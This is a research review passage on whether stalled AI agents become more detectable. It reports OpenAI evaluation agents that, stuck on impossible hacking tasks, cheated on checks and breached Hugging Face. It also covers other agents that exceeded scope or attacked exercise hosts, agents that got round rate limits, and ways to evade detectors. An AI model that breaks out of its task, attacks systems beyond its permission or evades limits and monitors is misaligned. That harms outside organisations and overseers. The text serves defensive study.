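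The next alert in OpenAI's account came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. A monitoring tool detected unusual requests about identities and access rights, from separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

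The sensors had therefore picked up important parts of the problem in June and early July, and the failure was mostly in interpreting what they recorded. A port sweep is unsurprising in an evaluation that asks agents to hack, so OpenAI might have learned more from evidence that an agent had run out of legitimate options than from further evidence of hacking.

That evidence was in the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI now monitors much more widely. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded this monitoring with the incident in mind, so the claim is weaker evidence than an alert raised at the time would have been.

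### Signs of a stall or signs of an attack?

The incidents produced many visible signs, but few of them pointed to a stuck agent in particular.

| Sign | Who could see it | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic through Tor | AISI | Someone is hiding a connection |
| Port sweep | OpenAI | Someone is looking for targets |
| Outage of the package store | OpenAI | Overload, from a fault, a stall or an attack |
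| Unauthorised user on the package store | OpenAI | Someone is securing access |
| New identities pressing for approval of code | The maintainer and GitHub | Someone is trying to get bad code accepted |
| Several anomalies at once | Hugging Face | Intrusion |
| Thousands of failed actions | Hugging Face | Trial and error |
| Requests for help with impossible tasks | OpenAI, on its own server | Stuck agents |

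Most of these signs would also reveal a human intruder. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing detection rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face, and has matched rules to each stage of the attack. Elastic has an interest in saying so, and matching rules to an attack afterwards is easier than detecting it as it happens. Still, the rules are designed to detect activity such as the use of stolen credentials and movement between machines, which does not depend on whether an agent is stuck.

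The failed actions come closest to a stall signal that the target could use. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the 17,600 actions failed and "went nowhere". A stuck agent would also produce many failures, but this attack was succeeding. Together, the attempts gradually opened a path, and Hugging Face stresses how quickly agents can replace a route that fails. It would have been a serious mistake for a defender to dismiss the failures as the work of a stuck intruder.

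Whether these agents were stuck depends on which goal they are measured against. Many were stuck on their assigned tasks for a long time and put enormous effort into one idea, fooling a check that did not exist. This behaviour, spread across hundreds of agents, fits the definition of a fixation. But the same agents made rapid progress in their attack on Hugging Face, which could see only the attack. When a strong agent stalls on one system, another organisation may therefore see only a new, successful intrusion, with no record of the failure that led to it.

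The clearest signs of a stall were on OpenAI's server. Between 7 and 13 July, Wijk and colleagues classified 19,261 board messages as questions or requests, compared with 37,386 that shared information or ideas and 6,716 that reported results. One request for help contained the words "TASK_IMPOSSIBLE". A simple text search could have found it, but only someone with access to the stored messages could have run it.

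The store also contained about 18.8 million entries that were not messages. Based on a random sample chosen by an AI model, Wijk and colleagues believe that more than 90% of these related to agents cheating on cyber tasks, and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Agents had been writing files to an earlier store since April, so a detector that learned its baseline during those months might treat some of the abuse as normal.

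### Do impossible tasks cause this?

OpenAI's figures show a strong link between unsolved tasks and the message board. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet this group accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. (Some of the 198 may be merely very hard. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.)

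These percentages give a rough measure of the link. If the 93% counts each task once, then

P(discussed | never solved) / P(discussed | solved) = (0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

Tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as tasks that at least one model had solved.

The calculation counts tasks, not agents, so it doesn't show that impossibility makes an agent 47 times as likely to break the rules. Agents would naturally use a board to ask about tasks they couldn't do. They may also have longer to find the board when a task is impossible, because they may keep working until their budget runs out, whereas an agent with a solvable task can finish and leave. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed an agent.

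Similar behaviour has appeared in tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. These cases resemble the search for a missing text file that Jha and colleagues described.

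AISI had seen something similar in another cyber evaluation, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and triggered a security alert. Similar behaviour at two organisations is unlikely to be a coincidence. But none of these cases is a controlled comparison of the same agents on solvable and impossible versions of a task, so they can't show how much of the behaviour is due to the task being impossible.

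Training is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI's review found that agents were sometimes rewarded during training for working around a missing tool. For example, one agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but the website had no way to do this. The agent explored its environment, found an unauthorised way to change the time, and was rewarded. This kind of probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

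Impossible or broken tasks may therefore have taught the behaviour as well as triggering it. Once an agent has learned that going outside its task works, it may do so without getting stuck first. This would fit AISI's finding that some agents acted out of scope when they had what they needed to solve the task.

Greater capability alone does not seem to make agents break the rules more often. In its study of cheating, AISI found that every model tried to cheat on some cyber evaluations, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more. However, a stronger agent can do much more damage when it breaks the rules.

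The incidents also don't show that strong agents have stopped looping. No one counted loops in either incident, so we can't compare them with the loop rates from penetration tests. An agent could easily repeat a failed command many times before trying another organisation's server. However, OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, unlike Model F in the tests by Seah and colleagues.

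### The stuck agents that nobody counted

Both investigations started with agents that had done something wrong. Measuring how often a stall leads to out-of-scope escalation would also require counting the agents that got stuck but stayed within their task.

In OpenAI's case, that group could be large. The company launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the main board. If it launched 20,000 and spread them evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had tasks that no model has solved. Even if every agent on the board was one of these, 73% of the 4,400 would have stayed off it. Some of those agents may have looped or quit, and others may have cheated on their own. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined cannot show how common each outcome was, because OpenAI selected them by looking for signs of the board or the attack.

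AISI's 112 other runs are just as hard to interpret without knowing how many of those agents got stuck. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Anthropic ran a much larger search after incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. It found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. The AISI incident was not one of the four. Behaviour this serious therefore seems rare across all transcripts, but it could still be fairly common among agents with impossible tasks and a way out. These scans looked for misconduct, so they do not show how many agents failed quietly.

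The missing safeguards also limit what the incidents show about everyday use. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave models the harness and instructions from its coding product, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A company's own agents may therefore be much less likely to behave this way than the agents in the incidents, but an attacker who builds a harness has no reason to include those instructions.

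## How much of a stuck agent's activity reaches the defender?

Most of the agents' 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed, but a failed action does not always set off an alert. Measuring how often it does requires a record of what the agent did and a matching record of what the target's sensors detected. The StealthBench benchmark has only the first, and uses language models to judge how far the agent exposed itself. Two studies of simulated networks have both, because real monitoring software was running while the agents attacked.

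### StealthBench

Dawson and Wood (2026) tested in *StealthBench* whether agents that break into a system also avoid giving themselves away. They started from 11 real runs in which security agents had behaved carelessly. In one, an agent found a working key to a web service and pasted it into a file that it sent to the target, which put the key in the target's logs. They built 14 tasks from such cases, each a small web application with a flaw that an agent can exploit carefully or carelessly.

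Eight models made 771 usable attempts of up to 50 turns each. The instructions told the agent to investigate the target and recover a flag, and did not mention stealth. Three language models then judged each run, using its full record and a description of the kind of mistake the task was designed to test for. A run failed this check if at least two judges found a mistake.

The main measure is the safe success rate, the share of all runs in which the agent solved the task and passed the check. The reckless solve rate is the share of all runs in which it solved the task but failed the check. A third measure, Stealth@Solve, averages the judges' scores (from 0 to 1) over solved runs only. The table shows results overall and for four of the eight models. The last column is calculated from the others.

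| Model | Runs | Solved, passed the check | Solved, failed the check | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 53.8% | 27.4% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 52.5% | 39.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 34.8% | 29.0% | 36.2% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 34.8% | 6.1% | 59.1% |
| All eight models | 771 | 43.8% | 24.5% | 31.6% |

No model solved more than 54% of its runs cleanly. Trinity was the most careful when it succeeded, averaging a score of 0.84, but it solved only 47 of 115 runs. Kimi K3 solved 91 of 99 runs but failed the check in 39 of those.

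Across all the models, the agent exposed itself in 189 of the 527 solved runs (36%), so careless or noisy behaviour is not specific to stalls. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the flag by creating a harmless new project, then overwrote an existing one. A defender who noticed the overwrite would have learned that an intruder was present, but would have been wrong to conclude that it was stuck.

Most of the stalls are probably among the 244 unsolved runs. The judges read those too, but the paper reports verdicts only for solved runs. Dawson and Wood have released the trajectories and the verdicts, so another researcher could work out whether agents that failed the task failed the check more often.

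That comparison would still reflect the judges' opinions. The judges read whole trajectories, unlike a sensor on the target. They agreed unanimously on 88% of the runs, but they could still be wrong. All three were also among the models under test, and no human experts checked their verdicts.

The check also covers much more than noise. In a task about an advertising company's user accounts, 67% of runs solved it carelessly, typically by altering real accounts or creating one with high privileges. The company might find out because its staff could no longer log in, even if no detection system raised an alert. An agent could also pass a check about handling passwords even after scanning the whole site. The 24.5% therefore measures poor discipline and is not a detection rate. Dawson and Wood leave the comparison with commercial detection software to future work.

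### What agents do at a rate limit

One StealthBench task comes close to a test of stalling. It involves a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, and it works like this:

1. The agent sends requests to a web service to look for a flaw.
2. If it sends too many, the service refuses them with an error code that means "too many requests" or "forbidden".
3. A careful agent responds by slowing down. A careless one keeps scanning at full speed.

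The eight models attempted this task 42 times and solved it nine times, but the judges failed all nine successful runs.

In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, by which it meant making the best use of its remaining requests. It spent them on more keys, more connection types and ways round the limit. Throughout, it fixated on an unproductive theory that it could trick the service into sending requests on its behalf. The service was already counting requests while this happened.

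Agents in other tasks also tried to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol met a rate limit on a staff directory and began changing the part of each request that identifies its source and packing several attempts into one request. GLM 5.2 noticed that a limit on one-time passwords did not apply to attempts sent in a batch, and moved from a small demonstration to hundreds of attempts. Dawson and Wood chose these examples because the agents had written out their reasoning, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

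The harness may have encouraged this behaviour, because it cut off any command after 30 seconds while some of the limits required a 60-second wait. An agent that tried to wait that long in a single command would have failed. It could have split the wait into several shorter pauses, and the clean solution needed no waiting at all. But once an agent had taken the wrong approach, the cutoff made waiting harder and a workaround more attractive. Repeating the test with a longer cutoff would show how much this mattered.

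A server has to count requests to enforce a rate limit, so a defender can find the first refusal in the log and see what the visitor does next. This makes a stall at a rate limit much easier to observe than one where the agent misreads something and turns to a debugger on its own machine. StealthBench did not measure whether any detection software would have raised an alert.

### Attacks on monitored networks

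In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues set an attacking agent against a defending agent on realistic practice networks. The networks ran Wazuh, a program that collects logs from many machines and raises alerts, and Velociraptor, which lets administrators inspect and control machines remotely. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had the administrators' passwords and a description of the network.

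The most detailed record comes from a military exercise that simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with Claude Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender. The attacker began by scanning the external-facing mail servers. Within 32 minutes, Wazuh had raised 4,157 alerts, about 130 a minute. The defender noticed, and 16 minutes later it had blocked the attacker's address at both outer firewalls and on the mail servers.

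The attacker then spent about six hours locked out. It disguised its address, tried to tunnel through a remote-access gateway, and wrote its own programs to guess passwords through that gateway. None of this gave it control of a machine, and the testers ended the exercise. Over those six hours, the defender's monitoring recorded 757 dropped packets (blocked pieces of network traffic), about two a minute, and no new connections.

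The attack was most visible to the defender before the agent stalled. The rates of alerts and dropped packets can't be compared directly because they measure different things, and the block stopped most of the attacker's traffic from reaching anything that would log it. The defender's count probably also missed some activity, because the password-guessing programs reached login prompts through the gateway. Even so, an alert for sudden bursts would have caught the agent while it was exploring, hours before anyone could have called it stuck.

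In a second run on the same network, a smaller model, alias2-mini, took over the defence. The attacker made thousands of password attempts on the mail and web services and sent 21 phishing emails. The testers stopped it after 4 hours and 39 minutes because it was cycling without progress. The defender never detected the attacker. All the attacks hit the outward-facing part of the network, and the defender was watching the internal part. A stuck agent can therefore be very active on a target's own servers without the defender noticing.

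Detection also did not guarantee a successful defence. On a simulated company network, the defender took about two hours to notice the attacker. The defender recorded 6,192 attempts to guess passwords over SSH, blocked the source and changed the passwords across the network. But it left the factory passwords on its own monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to them, found the defender's password changes in the logs and used a new administrator password to take over the network.

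In sessions longer than eight hours, the harness compressed the agent's memory and lost some of its findings, and the agent then rescanned machines it had already mapped. Stalls caused by forgetting can therefore send repeated traffic to the same target. When attackers could not reach their intended targets, they turned to the platform that hosted the exercise and to the defender's own machine, until the researchers told them not to. Sensors on the practice network might not have recorded those attempts.

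### Five attackers with the same habits

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) carried out 20 further runs on the same two networks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to the Russian, Chinese and North Korean states. Under each imitation, it attacked each network twice, once against a Claude defender and once against alias2-mini.

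The imitations made little difference to how the agents began. In all 20 runs, the agent scanned the network, looked for running services and tried to guess passwords. None disguised its traffic or cleaned up its traces in the ways some of these groups are known for. This is good evidence that the behaviour is consistent, at least for one model in one harness.

On the company network, every attacker took over at least two machines, and most got well inside, although one got no further than the two firewalls. On the military network, which divides its machines into separate segments, all but one attacker failed to take over any machines, and that one succeeded only after the defender's session had ended. Many of the blocked attackers ran out of options well before the end of their sessions, which lasted about five and a half hours, and began scanning repetitively. Balassone and colleagues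 report between 5,000 and 50,000 or more password guesses in runs against the Claude defender, and over 80,000 in one run against alias2-mini.

This roughly compares attackers that mostly made progress with attackers that mostly did not. The medians below are calculated from the detection times of individual runs.

| | Company network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers detected | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
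| Attackers never detected | 3 | 1 |
| No usable detection result | 0 | 3 |
| Median time to detection, where detected | 35 minutes | About 20 minutes |

(The paper's text counts three undetected attackers in all, but its results for individual runs list four.)

The blocked attackers were perhaps a little easier to detect, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and the networks differed in layout. The timing makes it doubtful that stalls were responsible. On the military network, all six detections came within 90 minutes, four of them within 25. The usual triggers were scanning and failed logins, which these agents produced from the start. Some agents may already have been stuck when the defender noticed them, but the paper doesn't report when each stall began.

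The only attacker that went undetected on the military network made more than 80,000 guesses. Any server that recorded those guesses would have shown an enormous number of failed logins, so the defender probably either didn't look at the records or misinterpreted them. The amount of activity a stuck agent generates is a poor guide to whether anyone will react.

Some successful attackers were much quieter. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, usually because the defender had not changed the tool's default password, and used it to send commands to other machines. To a network sensor, these commands looked like normal administration. The agent imitating North Korea's Lazarus Group controlled the whole network within 84 minutes, and the Claude defender never detected it. An attacker with trusted access has little need to guess, so a detector that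 looks for failures would tend to miss the most successful intrusions.

### How far the networks resemble real ones

The attackers' instructions complicate both studies, because the agent was told to work slowly, avoid repeating a failed command, and consider how each action would look in the logs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the agent was noisy anyway, and warn that their results probably overestimate how easily a defender would detect a stealthier attacker.

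But the same instructions also ranked the available methods, with full password guessing and broad scanning last, for use when quieter methods had failed. If three different approaches to a goal failed, the agent was supposed to go back to reconnaissance. An agent that ran out of ideas and then started scanning again, or tried thousands of passwords, was partly following the researchers' instructions. Balassone and colleagues used the same base instructions, so their runs aren't an independent check. It is still unknown whether a stuck agent becomes noisy without such a ranking.

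The defenders also had a head start in which to prepare, and they knew from their instructions that an attacker would soon arrive. Most security staff have no such warning and must pick out an attack from the activity of real users, so detection within 20 minutes on a practice network may not carry over to an ordinary company.

AISI let AI models and coding agents probe its own cloud infrastructure for configuration mistakes, and its monitoring flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials, meaning attempts to take on another identity's access rights. This is a small example, but it shows that monitoring on a working system can pick up an agent's repeated attempts. The alert alone would not show whether the attempts came from a stuck agent or from one working systematically through a list of identities.

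The best-known case of a criminal attack is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude to do most of the work, and at the campaign's peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

A human would struggle to keep up such a pace, and false credentials are likely to cause failed logins. However, Anthropic detected the campaign as the model's provider, so its figures cover only what was visible on its side. They don't show how many failures the targets' sensors recorded, or whether those failures came in long stalls or as brief errors in a successful attack. The average rate at Hugging Face was below three actions a minute, which suggests that speed varies too much between attacks to be a sign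 of a stuck agent.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies compares an agent's visibility while it is stuck with its visibility while it is making progress in the same run. Comparing failed runs with successful ones can't isolate the effect of being stuck, because a failed run may also involve a harder target or a better defender.

A direct measure would divide the alerts in each kind of stretch by the number of actions:

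R = (alerts while stuck / actions while stuck) / (alerts while progressing / actions while progressing)

If R is above 1, an action during a stall sets off more alerts on average than an action during progress. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions while making progress and sets off 30 alerts, then takes 140 actions while stuck and sets off 35. R = (35/140) / (30/60) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so an action during the stall sets off half as many alerts on average. The stall still produces more alerts in total because it includes more actions.

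What counts as an action could change the answer. The attackers on the military network used Hydra, a program that can try thousands of passwords after a single command. The number of alerts per action will be very high if the command counts as one action, but may be low if each guess counts. A study would need to report both figures, since the operator sees the command and the target receives the guesses.

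Researchers would also have to mark the stalled stretches without looking at the alerts, or they might label the stretches with the most alerts as stalls. They would need to separate scanning from other work too, because early scanning often counts as progress and triggers more alerts than most other things an agent does.

Balassone and colleagues collected logs from both the attacker and the defender in all 20 runs, so they may already have enough data for a first estimate. Their military runs are especially suitable because they contain long stalls. But the defenders blocked some attackers partway through, and a blocked agent sets off fewer alerts because its traffic no longer arrives. A cleaner experiment would keep the sensors running for the whole attack and let nobody intervene.

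## How are human intruders and automated tools caught?

Scanning and failed logins usually exposed the attacker in the runs by Balassone and colleagues. Defenders looked for both long before language-model agents existed. Their methods for catching automated tools use failure as evidence, so they are the closest thing to a stall detector already in use. Studies of human attackers are newer and give some idea of whether a stuck person is easier to notice than one making progress.

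### Port scans

A port scanner searches a network for machines and services that respond. Most of its connection attempts fail because it has no list of which ones exist. Harmless visitors usually have the address of a real server, so their attempts fail less often. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) introduced Threshold Random Walk, a detector based on this difference.

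The detector keeps a score for each outside address. The score is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the visitor's record of successes and failures if it is a scanner, divided by the probability of the same record if it is harmless. In the paper's main example, harmless visitors succeed 80% of the time and scanners 20%. Each result therefore changes the score as follows:

- A failure multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
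- A success multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4.

The alarm threshold depends on the errors the defender will accept. To catch 99% of scanners while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless visitors, the defender sets the threshold at 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. If the score falls to 1/99, the detector clears the visitor.

The score starts at 1. Three failures in a row raise it to 64, which is too low to trigger the alarm, and a fourth raises it to 256, which triggers it. If the visitor also has some successes, the alarm comes when failures outnumber successes by four. For example, a visitor that fails three times, succeeds once and then fails twice more has scores of 4, 16, 64, 16, 64 and 256, so the detector flags it on the sixth attempt.

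Because the score moves in large steps, the detector in the example is more accurate than its targets require. If a harmless visitor succeeds 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that the detector raises an alarm before clearing the visitor is 1 in 257, or about 0.4%.

Jung and colleagues tested the detector on a day of connection records from each of two research laboratories in Berkeley. One had about 132,000 network addresses, most of them unused, and the other had 512. They compared the detector with the scan detectors in Bro and Snort, two intrusion detection systems, leaving known worms and visitors to ports that attackers commonly targeted out of the comparison.

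| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger laboratory: scanners caught | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Larger laboratory: alarms that were correct | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Larger laboratory: average addresses contacted before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| Smaller laboratory: scanners caught | 99.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Smaller laboratory: alarms that were correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
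| Smaller laboratory: average addresses contacted before the alarm | 4.1 | 36.9 | 6.0 |

These results are impressive, but there was no independent list of scanners to check them against. Of the 813 scanners at the larger laboratory, Jung and colleagues labelled 692 as such because each had failed to connect to 80% or more of the machines it tried. The detector looks for the same property, and the researchers acknowledge that the argument is "nearly circular". The detector also caught every scanner that Bro had flagged at the two laboratories, which is better evidence.

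The detector also wrongly flagged only 30 of 2,811 harmless visitors, or 1.1%. Nearly all of these were web crawlers, which do scan sites, or proxies, which pass on requests from many users. But scanners made up 22% of the visitors in this comparison, and the base-rate problem that Axelsson described would appear if they were much rarer. If only one visitor in a thousand were a scanner, then among 100,000 visitors the detector would catch about 96 of the 100 scanners and wrongly flag about 1,066 harmless visitors, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

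The test would often fail to detect a stuck agent, because it counts only a visitor's first contact with each address. An agent that sends a failing command to the same server a hundred times changes its score once. The test also counts a connection as successful if the server answers, even if the server then rejects the password. The agent that guessed SSH logins on Tr0ll for about ten cycles would therefore have recorded one success and looked slightly more harmless.

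The test detects a scanner's unfamiliarity with the network. An agent is likely to be unfamiliar with the network at the start of an attack, but may know it well by the time it gets stuck. By the paper's formula, the detector needs an average of 5.4 attempts to catch a scanner that succeeds 20% of the time, and 11.8 to catch one that succeeds 40% of the time. An attacker can also hide a scan among visits to servers it already knows.

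Harmless visitors may fail more often too. Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services on many networks come and go, so a visitor trying an outdated address might look more like a scanner.

### Guessed passwords and calls home

The usual defence against password guessing is a limit on failed logins. Fail2ban, a free program for Linux servers, by default blocks an IP address after five failures within ten minutes. This kind of rule is better than the scan test for detecting some stalls, because it counts repeated failures on one machine.

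An attacker can stay under the limit by guessing slowly. Four guesses every ten minutes add up to 576 a day, or 576,000 at that rate from each of a thousand addresses. The attacker can also try one common password on many accounts, so that no single account has a run of failures.

In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) detected distributed SSH brute-forcing by looking for a rise in failed logins across a whole site and then working out which addresses were involved. This only works if the attack is large enough to raise the total noticeably, and a single stuck agent trying a few dozen passwords probably wouldn't raise it enough.

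Defenders can detect malicious software inside a network by the regular timing of its traffic. The software often contacts its controller at fixed intervals to fetch instructions, which security staff call beaconing. A detector groups connections by machine and destination, then measures the gaps between them. If a machine contacts the same unfamiliar server almost exactly every 60 seconds all night, a program is probably responsible.

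Many harmless programs also check for updates or new mail on a schedule, so the detector has to check the destination as well as the timing. Software that contacts its server only once a day provides little data, just six intervals in a week, and random delays can make those uneven. Spreading the connections over several destinations breaks the pattern into shorter pieces.

Beaconing is also weak evidence of whether an attack is making progress, because the software can keep contacting the attacker's server either way. And if an agent runs on the attacker's own machine, as the one attacking Tr0ll did, its traffic to and from the model never crosses the target's network.

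### Professionals facing decoys

The Tularosa Study is the largest detailed study of human attackers covered here. Its participants were red-teamers, professionals who test organisations by attacking them with permission. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Each worked alone for a day on a copy of the same simulated network, looking for weaknesses and valuable information.

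The network had 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. They also told some participants in each half that there might be deception on the network, which gave four groups.

| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported, per person | EternalBlue success messages | EternalBlue failure messages |
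|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 235 | 1,121 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 95 | 1,092 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 93 | 3,015 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 107 | 1,098 |

Some of the real machines were vulnerable to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. The message counts, which leave out three people, come from software that read the participants' screen recordings.

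Decoys wasted a lot of the participants' effort. Where decoys were present, 52% of commands that contained a network address included a decoy's address, and 35% of the packets participants sent went to decoys. Participants with decoys named an average of 23 real machines in their commands, compared with 32 for those without.

People who faced decoys without being warned about them saw nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think they kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. The lower count in the warned group, which faced the same decoys, fits this explanation. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant and could be due to a few unusually persistent people.

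The login records are stronger evidence. Twenty-two of the 30 unwarned participants tried to log in to a decoy at least once, by hand or through an exploit, compared with 11 of the 30 warned participants, a significant difference.

Yet the warned participants set off more alerts overall. On average, they triggered about 17,900 alerts for simple contact with a decoy, compared with 12,700 for the unwarned group. They also touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. The unwarned participants triggered more alerts for repeatedly probing one machine. A defender who looked only at the total would therefore have paid more attention to people searching widely than to people stuck on one target.

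Everyone who faced decoys triggered an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The decoys worked very well, but their success doesn't depend on anyone being stuck, because a person exploring the network for the first time is likely to touch one. Agents on practice networks likewise set off alerts when they began scanning.

### Does frustration make people noisy?

One participant, who had not been warned about the decoys, called the results "extremely frustrating and somewhat confusing" and still believed that several of the machines were vulnerable. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings at the end of the day. In both groups with decoys, people who felt more frustrated also tended to feel more surprised, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.71.

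Neither paper reports that decoys made people significantly more frustrated, though people did report more confusion. Neither paper tests whether the most frustrated people set off the most alerts. The 2021 paper says that deception made some attackers slower and more cautious, while others became less careful, perhaps from frustration. If frustration affects people in opposite ways, it would be an unreliable general signal for detecting intruders.

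The earlier case study *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes four exercises in which a three-person red team attacked a working research network and explained its thinking aloud. In the first exercise, the team didn't know about the decoys and aimed 83% of its exploits at them, although decoys made up only 19% of the machines in that part of the network. The attackers noticed that many exploits were failing, but they were more likely to suspect a typing mistake or an unreliable tool than a decoy.

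In the third exercise, the researchers warned the attackers about decoys that weren't there. The attackers spent a lot of time looking for them and confidently identified some real machines as fake. In the fourth, the attackers received the decoy system's user guide. They avoided detection by using slower, older methods and sending no packets on the network. A person's beliefs about why an attempt failed can therefore affect how visible the next one is.

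Reeves and Ashenden (2025), in *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’*, found that attackers who knew about deception took longer paths through a network, but defenders did not need more decoys to detect them. This supports the idea that a warning can slow people down without helping them avoid detection.

Adding 50 decoys in the Tularosa study doubled the number of machines, so participants had more to scan and more chances to fail. Ferguson-Walter reports 42% more intrusion detection alerts per person when decoys were present, but some of that increase could come from the extra machines. Participants faced no live defenders and no consequences for being noisy, and one day is much shorter than most of their usual jobs, so real intruders might be more patient.

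### Do people persist when an approach fails?

The sunk cost fallacy is the tendency to continue a failing course of action because of the effort already spent on it. It resembles fixation in an AI agent, although the causes may be quite different. In *Adversarial Cognitive Engineering (ACE)*, Johnson, Van Tassel and colleagues tested the fallacy with a game in which players tried to catch a fictional cyber thief. Most players wasted resources as the fallacy predicts. The game was abstract, so it shows more about how people make such decisions than about how they behave during an intrusion.

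IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, later set up a programme called ReSCIND to use attackers' human biases against them. According to IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks*, the aim is to waste attackers' time and effort and to expose them sooner. Ferguson-Walter managed the programme.

The most useful ReSCIND results on persistence come from *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 61 people spent two days attacking a simulated business network of 38 machines. Forty-one of them faced traps, each designed to exploit a particular bias, and the other 20 faced no traps.

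Overall, the traps worked. In the second experiment, people who faced the traps directed 50% of their commands at machines on the route to the target, compared with 68% in the control group. The traps also increased alerts on one important machine. Both differences were statistically significant.

The trap aimed most directly at sunk cost was a password-protected decoy. In the first experiment, 18 of the 19 participants came across it and ten interacted with it. But when Beltz and colleagues estimated each trap's separate effect on the number of alerts, this decoy was associated with a count 0.85 standard deviations lower. A trap that offered a risky shortcut, someone else's notes about login details, was associated with a count 0.99 standard deviations higher.

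One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that people can try to unlock a copied file on their own machine, just as AI agents can crack password hashes without contacting the target. Several traps also sat close together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who persists must be producing activity that defenders can detect.

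Another trap changed an ordinary command so that it closed the attacker's session. An attacker who kept using the command would have to log in again each time, which should have clearly increased SSH logins, but there was no noticeable rise.

Beltz and colleagues also designed something close to a stall detector for people. It would have treated repeated identical commands, skipped checks and untested assumptions as signs that an attacker was acting without much reflection. A second detector would have checked whether the attacker changed tools or routes after a failure. The team developed the first detector late in the project and never delivered it as software, and they didn't implement the second. The accuracy of both is therefore unknown, even on a practice network.

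Other ReSCIND teams say little about persistence. SRI's *ASCEND* describes hacking contests with 327 participants from 59 countries, but the contests focused on other biases. Charles River Analytics says its best results came from people's fear of losing what they had gained and their habit of judging by resemblance. GrammaTech included sunk cost among the fourteen biases it studied. The programme has shown that defenders can distract attackers but has much less evidence that a stuck attacker is easier to catch.

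### Signs of a person at the keyboard

People type unevenly, make mistakes and stop to think. A defender can see some of this even when the connection is encrypted. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) showed that an interactive SSH session sent each keystroke in its own packet, so anyone watching the traffic could measure the gaps between keystrokes. Since 2023, OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, has by default sent keystrokes at fixed intervals and added fake ones to hide these gaps. Monitoring software on the server may still detect roughly when the characters arrive.

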